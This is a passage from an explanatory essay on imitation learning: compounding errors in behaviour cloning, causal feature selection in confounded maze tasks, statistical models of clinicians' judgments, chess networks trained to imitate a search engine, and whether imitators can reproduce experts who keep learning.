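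*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this problem for behaviour cloning and for language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. It compares the imitator's error over a whole sequence with that of the best available candidate. For methods that learn by predicting one step at a time, the ratio of these errors can grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. In the delivery example, the ratio is 50. Comparing whole drives would have led the engineer to B, but according to the paper, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better in the worst case. It is still partly unknown whether questioning the expert could overcome this limit.

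### Actions that are never exactly right

The earlier definition counts an error whenever the imitator's choice differs from the expert's, which works poorly for continuous actions such as steering. If the expert turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the clone turns it by 3.1, the error is probably harmless. But counting every such difference would put the clone's error rate close to 100% and make the quadratic bound useless. For steering, the analysis has to consider how large the errors are and whether they grow.

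Suppose a cart is s metres to the right of a line it should follow, and its deviation doubles at every step unless the steering, a, corrects it:

s_(t+1) = 2 · s_t + b · a_t

The value of b is 1 or −1, depending on which way the steering works. The expert's rule is a = −2s when b = 1 and a = 2s when b = −1, and each returns the cart to the line in one step. In the recordings, the cart starts exactly on the line and stays there, so the expert never steers and the recordings fit both values of b.

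An imitator that steers by a = k · s multiplies its deviation by 2 + b · k at every step. This factor is at least 2 for one of the two values of b, whatever k is. With that value of b, an error of one millimetre grows to more than a metre in 10 steps. To stay within a metre of the line for 30 steps, the imitator would have to start with an error of less than a nanometre.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that methods that learn only from recordings cannot avoid this exponential growth if the system may be unstable, as the cart is. They also prove that even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves, the imitator's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's recordings. This can happen when the expert's and the imitator's policies are both smooth and have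 no randomness, because the imitator's mistaken corrections can make deviations grow.

This doesn't conflict with the results for discrete actions, where the loss grows at most as a power of the number of steps. The theorem of Foster and colleagues limits how often the imitator departs from the expert's actions by any amount. A clone whose steering is always slightly off departs from them on every drive, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it even if its average steering error is small.

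Simchowitz and colleagues find that ordinary cloning avoids compounding errors if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. In the cart example, a single recording that started off the line would show which way to steer. Collecting only flawless demonstrations may therefore make the expert harder to copy. They also report evidence that more complex policies help, including those that use action chunking.

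### The wrong compass and the long maze

The windy mazes of Tagor and colleagues test misleading features and compounding errors together. The imitator can't observe which way the robot ant faces, and its compass is a collider on the path

action ← body direction → compass ← wind → outcome

Relying on the compass harms a clone when the wind changes. Suppose the wind always pushed the needle 20 degrees clockwise during the demonstrations. The clone would learn to treat a reading of 110 degrees as a heading of 90. If the wind later pushed the needle 20 degrees the other way, the same reading would mean a heading of 130, and the clone would be off by 40 degrees. In the simulation, the wind comes in gusts, and imitators that rely on the compass steer into walls when the wind changes.

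Each step has 35 recorded numbers, so applying the sequential π-backdoor criterion to all 1,000 steps could give the imitator up to 35,000 inputs near the end of a run. Tagor and colleagues use a short sliding window instead. They draw the diagram for k + 1 steps, find suitable features there, and reuse the same pattern throughout the run. With k = 10, the imitator needs only a few hundred inputs.

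The assumptions behind the window are that past events affect the present for only a limited time and that the mechanisms don't change. These assumptions suit simulated physics because each moment depends mainly on the one before. A gust that outlasted the window would violate them, as would a hidden goal that the expert pursued for the whole run. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

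**The results.** The researchers also built mazes for a simulated humanoid with 21 controls, in which earth tremors disturb a vibration sensor. The experts were themselves trained policies, and even they couldn't observe the wind or the tremors. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn are the two new methods, which practise in the maze:

| | Medium ant maze | Large ant maze | Medium humanoid maze | Large humanoid maze |
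|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Cloning, all features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Cloning, causally chosen features | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |

Cloning worked in the ant mazes once the features were well chosen, but its success still fell as the tasks became harder. The clone's success was 88.9% of the expert's in the medium ant maze, 71.2% in the large ant maze and 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. In the large ant maze, the clone typically followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations didn't cover and couldn't get back to the path.

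Successful runs took about 300 steps in the medium ant maze, about 700 in the large one and more than 1,000 in the medium humanoid maze. If the clone had the same small chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at every step, its 88.9% success rate over 300 steps would fall to 76% over 700 and 68% over 1,000. Task length can therefore explain most of the decline between the ant mazes, but not the fall to 30.8% in the humanoid maze. The humanoid's body is also much harder to control.

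Practice didn't help imitators that used the wrong features. The versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn that kept the misleading sensors never reached the goal in the ant mazes and rarely did in the humanoid ones. Practice with the right features wasn't always enough either. Causal GAIL, an older method, also practises, but it has to get through the whole maze before it can learn much about the later parts. Its success rate was 74.1% in the medium ant maze, 7.3% in the large one and zero in both humanoid mazes.

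Tagor and colleagues built these confounded tasks by adding the disturbances and unreliable sensors to standard mazes. They also changed the disturbances between training and testing, which is why the sensors were so harmful. The near-zero scores depend on those choices, and a real robot's sensors might mislead it much less.

Averaged over the four mazes, Causal SQIL achieved 91.4% of the expert's success rate and Causal IQ-Learn 89.7%. Cloning on the chosen features achieved 73.8%, and no method that ignored the causal structure exceeded 5.6%. Each figure is the method's average success rate divided by the expert's, so the easier mazes count for more. If each maze counted equally, Causal IQ-Learn would score about 75%, no better than cloning on the chosen features at 76%. But that comparison depends heavily on the large humanoid maze, where Causal IQ-Learn succeeded in three of only 100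 test runs and cloning in eight of 100.

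## Statistical models of human judges built from the judges' own cues

Psychologists tested a version of the claim on people long before anyone proved theorems about imitation. They asked an expert, whom they call the judge, to assess a series of cases from a fixed list of features, which they call cues. They then fitted a simple formula to the expert's judgments, and this formula is the imitator.

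These studies come close to an ideal test of the claim. In most of them the judge saw only a written profile of each case, so the researchers could give the formula exactly the same cues. Each judgment was also separate from the others, so one mistake could not lead to the next.

### Capturing a judge's policy

Suppose an admissions tutor rates 100 applicants and sees only each one's test score, average grade and a score for the reference letters. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict her ratings from these three numbers. Psychologists call this method policy capturing. Goldberg (1970) explains in *Man Versus Model of Man* that they call the weights the judge's "policy" or "model". The regression fits the weights to the tutor's ratings and never uses the applicants' later results.

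By 1970, ten years of research had shown that, for many clinical decisions, a formula built from a judge's own cues predicts the judge's decisions about as well as the judge's repeated judgments agree with each other. Few people disputed this, but there was disagreement about whether the formulas explained anything. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgement*, wrote that a complex process, different for each clinician, lies between the information and the judgment. A "paramorphic" model predicts the judgments without necessarily describing that process. The word comes from mineralogy, where a paramorph is a mineral that has changed its crystal structure but kept its chemical composition.

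### Twenty-nine clinicians and their copies

Goldberg asked whether a formula fitted only to a judge's opinions could be more accurate than the judge. He used data from Paul Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic. The psychologists worked from each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed it depended on patterns across the questionnaire's scales that a weighted sum would miss.

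For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula to the ratings, using 11 scale scores as cues. He then compared the ratings and the formulas with the patients' actual diagnoses:

| | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical clinician's formula | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
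| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Goldberg found that 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied, though usually not by much. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians.

Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for a committee that admitted students to graduate school. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list his study among those they reviewed. The committee had made 111 judgments from four cues, and a formula fitted to these judgments had a correlation with the faculty's later ratings of the students that was 0.06 higher than the committee's own. Psychologists call the replacement of a judge by such a formula "judgmental bootstrapping". (The statistical method of resampling data that is also called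 bootstrapping has nothing to do with it.)

### Why a copy can beat the original

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought of cues as a lens. As the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, someone who predicts tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall views the weather through these cues, which are imperfect indicators of it. The lens model compares the way the cues relate to the truth with the way they relate to the judgment:

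r = G · Rs · Re + C · √(1 − Rs²) · √(1 − Re²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best linear formula for predicting it from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues in roughly the right way.
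- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that a linear formula can't express or doesn't include.

Replacing the judge with the linear formula that predicts her gives the copy's accuracy. A linear formula predicts itself perfectly, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears, leaving G · Re.

Suppose a clinician weights the cues almost correctly (G = 0.95), Rs and Re are both 0.8, and C is 0. Her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.61, while that of a regression fitted to her judgments is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If she is tired one day and distracted the next, she will judge identical patients differently. The regression is more accurate because it averages out these fluctuations instead of reproducing her policy exactly. A clone that sampled its judgments with the same frequencies as hers, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues,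 would make random errors as large as hers and score 0.61.

The copy loses its advantage if C is large enough. It beats the judge when

G · Re · (1 − Rs) > C · √(1 − Rs²) · √(1 − Re²)

The left side is what the copy gains by being consistent, and the right side is what it loses by ignoring everything outside the formula. In the example, the left side is 0.152 and the right side is 0.36 · C, so the clinician does better than the copy only if C is above 0.42.

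Goldberg's averages show both effects. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The copy therefore gained about 0.072 and lost about 0.046, a net gain close to the 0.028 he measured. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings was much easier to predict, with an Rs of 0.89, because their fluctuations largely cancelled out. This left little inconsistency to remove, and the copy of this average did slightly worse than the original.

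A statistical copy of a judge keeps the judge's systematic mistakes. If a clinician gives too much weight to a useless scale, the formula that copies her does too, in every case. This is why the typical copy scored 0.31 when the same 11 scales could have given 0.46.

### What the formula leaves out

A judge may be far more accurate than her copy if she combines cues in a way that a weighted sum can't express. Suppose a disorder is present exactly when a patient has one of two signs but not both, and the signs occur independently, each in half of all patients. A clinician who knows this is always right. But neither sign is informative by itself, so the regression gives both a weight of zero and the copy is useless. Rs and Re are both 0 and C is 1, so all of the clinician's accuracy comes from the second term.

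Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by a deliberately nonlinear rule that made size, shape and colour interact. One person's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, while a linear formula fitted to those judgments reached 0.89. The formula was more accurate because it was consistent, which more than made up for its having the wrong form.

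The formula may also lack some of the judge's cues. A doctor who meets her patients might notice that one is short of breath, while the formula has only the laboratory results. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, compared studies in which researchers supplied the value of every cue with studies in which judges had to work out the values themselves and often find the cues too. C averaged 0.03 when the values were supplied and 0.13 when they weren't, which suggests that judges were using information the researchers had not recorded. The average advantage of the copies was correspondingly smaller when judges worked out the values themselves, at 0.05 instead of 0.10.

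### Results across many studies

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and nearly 320,000 judgments. (The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the average for the statistical models of them was 0.64. The models' figure is G · Re calculated from the original cases, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test would use new cases.

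The copies' advantage averaged 0.11 when they copied novices but only 0.01 when they copied experts. Experts also had a much higher C (0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices). Expertise may allow people to use combinations of cues that a linear formula misses. But only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and those tasks differed from the novices' in other ways.

Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people making real decisions rarely get any. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 copies. These are the average differences in accuracy between copy and judge:

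| Field | Tasks | Copy's advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The intervals overlap so much that the differences between fields may be due to chance, and Kaufmann and Wittmann found no systematic differences. The high figure for psychology comes mostly from one study. In that study, eight students predicted people's scores on an attitude scale, and their copies gained 0.73 and 0.67 in two versions of the task. Without those two results, the average for psychology would be about 0.04.

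The overall advantage of 0.07 is also an average of very different results. The copies did better in 42 tasks but not in the other ten. In one medical study, ten clinicians and five students estimated patients' intelligence from their responses to inkblots. The copies' accuracy was 0.14 to 0.17 lower than the clinicians' and 0.19 lower than the students'.

Measurement error can hide part of a copy's advantage. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) corrected the terms of the lens model equation for this error in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. When Kaufmann and Wittmann later used the corrected terms for 44 of the tasks, the average advantage rose from 0.07 to 0.23. The larger figure estimates the advantage with perfect measurements, which nobody using such a formula will have.

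It remains unclear whether copying improves accuracy more for experts or for novices. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis, the copies' advantage was 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices, which agrees with Karelaia and Hogarth. In the smaller set of tasks, where they averaged the terms of the equation before combining them, the advantage was 0.13 over experts and 0.02 over novices, even without the corrections. Overall, the evidence suggests that a formula using the judge's cues is usually about as accurate as the judge and often somewhat more accurate.

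### Close predictions and different reasoning

The copies reproduced individual judgments less well than they reproduced accuracy. The correlation between a judge's judgments and the copy's predictions (Rs) averaged 0.80 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. If both follow bell curves, a judge and a copy with that correlation put a case on opposite sides of the average about 20% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is the judge's own inconsistency, which no formula could predict. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by showing her the same cases twice. If her errors on the two occasions are unrelated and her two sets of judgments correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model of her policy would correlate at only √0.64 = 0.80 with either set. A formula that reaches 0.80 has captured everything stable in her judgments. If her two sets correlated at 0.81, the limit would be 0.90, and the same formula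 would be missing part of her policy.

The weights in a formula are weak evidence of how the judge thinks, because very different weights can give similar predictions. Suppose five cues are independent and vary equally. A judge who weights them 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 makes predictions that have a correlation of 0.92 with those of someone who simply adds them up. Dawes made practical use of this in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, where he discusses formulas that give every cue the same weight, including one for choosing the Denver police's bullets. In Goldberg's data, adding three of the MMPI scales and subtracting two others gave a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses, higher than any clinician's. (Unlike the copies, this formula had been developed using actual diagnoses.)

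A linear formula can also fit a judge who never adds anything up. Suppose a clinician makes a diagnosis only when two signs are both present, and each sign occurs in half of her patients, independently of the other. She is completely consistent. The regression gives

prediction = 0.5 × first sign + 0.5 × second sign − 0.25

where each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its correlation with her diagnoses is 0.82, about the average Rs in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, so an Rs of this size doesn't show that a judge is weighing cues, or that she is inconsistent.

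Brunswik expected people to switch between cues that carry similar information, relying on an applicant's grades in one case and on her test score in another. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a regression can't show this switching, because it fits a single set of weights to all the cases.

The clinician's formula imitates her choices perfectly if it makes a diagnosis whenever its prediction is above 0.5, which happens only when both signs are present. Their strategies still differ, because she checks for both signs while the formula compares a weighted sum with a threshold. But they agree on all four possible combinations of signs, so no further cases could reveal the difference.

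## Same choices reached by a different procedure

The clinician who checked for two signs had only four combinations to judge. Most tasks have far more situations than anyone can record, so a record of an expert's choices does not determine what she would do in the unrecorded situations or how she decides.

### How much a record leaves open

Suppose a loan officer approves or rejects applications using five yes/no features, which allow 32 kinds of application. The bank's records cover 20 of these, and the officer always gives the same answer to the same kind. Each of the other 12 kinds could be approved or rejected, so 2¹² = 4,096 policies fit the records perfectly.

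All 4,096 policies use the same five features if, for each feature, the records contain two applications that differ only in that feature and got different answers. An imitator that uses exactly the officer's features could then have any of these policies.

If the records also covered the other 12 kinds of application, only one policy would fit them, but any number of procedures could produce that policy. The officer might work through a list of rules, compare each application with similar ones she remembers, or estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. A table with 32 entries would give the same answers, as would a program that follows any of these procedures and adds a few steps that don't change the result.

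According to premise 6, the difference in procedure doesn't matter as long as the choices or outcomes match, but they might stop matching if interest rates doubled. Similarly, the driver who searched a map and the driver who used a table chose differently when a street closed. Nobody could predict this difference from a list of past decisions, even a complete one.

### Changing the features

An engineer could learn more by setting the features herself and watching how the expert responds. De Haan and colleagues give a short proof in an appendix that this reveals which features cause the expert's actions. If the expert and the imitator respond identically to every setting, then the features that make no difference to the expert's action when someone sets them also make no difference to the imitator's. A feature makes no difference exactly when no arrow runs from it to the action in the causal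 diagram, so the two diagrams have the same arrows.

The proof assumes that influences don't cancel out. Suppose a driver brakes when exactly one of two lights is on, and the second light is on half the time at random. She brakes half the time whether the first light is on or off, so the first light seems to make no difference.

Knowing which features cause an action is not enough to determine the rule that connects them. Two yes/no features allow 16 rules for a yes/no action. Ten of these depend on both features, including "brake if both lights are on" and "brake if either light is on", and all ten have the same causal diagram. The driver's responses to every combination of lights would identify which of the ten rules she follows, but not whether she checks one light and then the other or counts the lights that are on.

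### Changing the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent has to know to keep choosing well when its environment changes. In their setting, the agent makes a single decision and knows what has changed. Each change is either local, meaning that it alters a variable without regard to the values of the others, or a random mixture of local changes.

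Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to isolate a patient, which is right if the patient is infected and wrong otherwise. She has no test, so she isolates whenever the chance of infection is above 0.5. We can't see any patients, but we can ask what she would do in different wards. In the first kind of ward, an accident has infected a known share q of patients at random. If a share p would have been infected anyway, the chance of infection is

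q + (1 − q) · p

If she starts isolating patients when q reaches 0.375, p must be 0.2.

In the second kind of ward, the hospital makes every patient share a room, and a drug then cures a known fraction of infections at random. If she stops isolating patients when that fraction reaches 0.375, the chance of infection before the drug must have been 0.8, because (1 − 0.375) × 0.8 = 0.5. We can therefore infer from her decisions alone that making everyone share a room raises the infection rate from 20% to 80%.

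Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the best choices under all local changes and their mixtures determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's success. Choices that are slightly worse than the best determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak influences. Conversely, an agent with a good approximate model can find good choices under these changes.

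The theorem shows that a robust agent's choices contain the information in a causal model, and Richens and Everitt call the two "informationally equivalent". But the agent doesn't have to use such a model to decide. The doctor could follow a rule written on a card, isolating patients above 0.375 in the first kind of ward and below 0.375 in the second. We could work out the same probabilities from the card, although she might know nothing about infection.

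The result also requires the agent to cope with every local change to the environment, which few real agents can do. It covers only decisions that don't affect the variables that determine success, so it excludes driving and chess, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results may not have learned how its actions change the environment.

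The theorem is mostly a warning about imitators. Richens and Everitt point out that data from one environment generally can't show which of two correlated variables causes the other. An imitator with unlimited records from the doctor's old ward could match her choices there perfectly and still lack what she knows about the new wards.

### Chess networks that imitate a search engine

Chess is a good test of premise 6 because we know how the expert works. The chess engine Stockfish searches through many sequences of future moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play without such a search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with a twentieth of a second per move. The networks learned to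 predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all, from the position. To play, a network rates every legal move and plays the highest-rated one.

The table compares their largest network with Stockfish and with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player 400 points stronger should win about 91% of the points:

| | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
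|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (the expert) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Largest network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network can't have memorised its answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. It has learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations closely, but not closely enough to match Stockfish's play. A gap of 412 Elo points means the network would score about 9% of the points in games against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect imitation is still beyond reach.

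Against human opponents in fast games on the website Lichess, the same network earned a rating of 2895, which they call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise caution about this label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. Online ratings are well above those from ordinary tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where human players have time to search more deeply.

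One way to tell the two procedures apart from the outside is to vary the thinking time. A chess engine that searches plays better when it has more time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points. A network without search does the same amount of computation for every position, so extra time doesn't improve its play. We would miss this difference if we saw only moves played at a fixed speed.

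Other weaknesses of Ruoss and colleagues' networks come from their inputs and training targets. In chess, a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The networks receive the current position but not the earlier moves, so they can't detect repetitions without a workaround. Stockfish uses the game's history when it plays, so the expert and the imitator did not have quite the same features. The training data also give every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however many moves it takes, so a network that has correctly learned these values has no basis for choosing mate in two over mate in ten.

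Unfamiliar games give more evidence about an imitator's procedure. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a cloned chess network followed the rules in positions very unlike those in its training data. But it adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and to Horde, in which one side has far more pawns than usual. A chess engine that searches can at least work out the consequences of moves in a position nobody has played before.

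### Look-ahead inside the network

Nobody programmed a search into these networks, but they might have learned something similar. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela's move-choosing network, used without Leela's search, takes future moves into account in some positions.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe one of these tests. The researchers changed a position slightly and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square at a time from the changed version into the original, and measured how much this reduced the chance of choosing the right move. Copying the activity for the square where the player's move after next should land had an unusually large effect. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural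 networks*, found evidence of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of several lines of play at once, though the amount of look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

An imitator may therefore rediscover part of the expert's procedure even though its training rewards only the answers, but it won't necessarily make the expert's choices. Leela's network has 15 layers, and Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, at a middle layer, but the final layers replaced that move with a worse one. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

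Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 such puzzles, and the look-ahead seemed to work normally. When they adjusted the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. The network's preference for safe play probably suits most positions in its training games, but it overrides the right answer in these unusual ones.

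Leela's network learns to imitate a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. So the network took the board position as input, looked ahead and found the expert's move, but played a different one. Most of this evidence comes from one network, and it's uncertain whether the networks of Ruoss and colleagues work the same way.

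### When the expert's move is the wrong one to copy

An imitator that uses a different procedure may do worse by copying the expert's choice. Suppose a sacrifice wins 90% of the time for an expert who searches, because she finds the precise moves that must follow, but 60% of the time for a network that sometimes misses those moves. If a quiet move wins 75% of the time for both, the network should play it even though the expert should sacrifice.

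Miłosz and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between imitating a search and playing without one. A second mismatch is distribution shift, because a weaker player reaches positions that the expert's games don't contain. The team started with the strongest network of this kind, which learned from Leela's searches and has the design described in *Chessformer* (2026). They then trained it through self-play without search, rewarding it for game results and penalizing it for abandoning moves that the original network ranked highly. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

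In a comparison run, a version of the network trained only on puzzles improved more at solving them than any other version but lost about 260 rating points in actual games. How often an imitator finds the correct move in a selected set of positions is therefore a poor measure of how well it plays, even if every answer in the set is right.

### Learning from a stronger language model

Engineers also train language models on text written by stronger ones. The imitator sees the same questions as the expert, but the expert's answers depend on knowledge that a limited set of answers may not reveal. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but in more targeted tests the models showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training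 answers covered poorly. They had picked up ChatGPT's style much more than its knowledge.

That result doesn't show that such imitation copies only style. In 2025, DeepSeek reported large improvements in mathematics and programming when it trained smaller models on worked solutions generated by its R1 model. Worked solutions contain much more information about the expert's method than short answers do.

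For example, a model that answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24 might have added 340 and 68, subtracted 72 from 480, or remembered the answer. All three procedures fit a record that contains only the question and the answer. If the record also includes the written steps, the imitator has to match those too, and a model that subtracts no longer matches an expert that adds.

This narrows the range of possible procedures but doesn't reduce it to one, because a process inside the model still has to produce each written step. As in chess, the output also may not reveal an answer that the model has already found. Sandmann and colleagues point to research on language models in which middle layers contained the correct answer but later layers overrode it, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user.

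### Experts who learn as they go

Most of the experts discussed so far followed a fixed policy, but people and some machines keep learning while they work. Suppose a chess program starts by playing at random and adjusts its own parameters after every game. An engineer records its first million games and trains a network to predict each move from everything recorded before it. She then fixes the network's parameters and lets it continue playing. Would the network keep improving as the program would?

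An imitator can copy a simple learner. Suppose a courier tries two roads and then always takes the one with the lower average time so far. An imitator with a log of her journeys can calculate the averages with a fixed formula and change roads when she does. It does this by updating its memory, without changing its parameters.

Sceptics argue that this approach fails for a learner like the chess program because the imitator can't do enough computation, even if it has all the right features. After a million games, the program's parameters result from a million adjustments, each starting from the one before. A network with 100 layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps each time it chooses a move, so it can't repeat all those adjustments. In terms of premise 4, the expert's policy is not among the candidates that training can find. Training will find the candidate that best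 reproduces the recorded play, which may copy the program well at each recorded stage but be unable to produce the next stage.

An imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the learning algorithm, but this would take far more computation than anyone has. The sceptics therefore expect the only practical way to learn what the program would become is to run its learning algorithm and actually update the parameters.

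One reply is that a language model can write notes and read them later. Each word it writes becomes an input for the next, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of sequential steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words can pass its results through those layers 10,000 times. The model also stores intermediate results for everything in its context, the text it can currently draw on, and later steps can use them. On this view, a long enough context can substitute for changing the model's parameters.

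The sceptics answer that the model always reads its notes with the same parameters. Some ideas make sense only to someone who already understands several others. If a new field has many layers of such ideas, the model may be unable to work through them all each time it reads its notes, however well it wrote them. The sceptics compare the model to someone from the Stone Age with a library of engineering textbooks, who could use a page about lasers only after years of study had changed how they read it.

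In one thought experiment, a language model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject and asked to develop the ideas further. Sceptics predict that it would fail. Their opponents think a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and to try another when one doesn't help. They also doubt that most expert work requires so much new understanding, since a model may already know most of what it needs. Nobody seems to have run the experiment.

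Another reply is to let the imitator's parameters change. The engineer could design a family of learning algorithms and use the demonstrations to choose the one whose behaviour develops most like the expert's. The imitator would then change its own parameters as it worked. She could also periodically retrain an ordinary model on its own successful work. In both cases, the sceptics might be right about fixed parameters, but that would no longer prevent her from imitating an expert who learns.

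An experiment could partly settle the dispute. The engineer could stop recording the chess program while it was still improving, say at a rating of 1,400, and train the imitator only on those games. If the imitator starts by playing at random and reaches 1,400 after ten games, it may only have learned to play like the program in its latest records. It would have to keep improving beyond 1,400, by finding strategies that appear nowhere in the records, to show that it had also copied the way the program learns.
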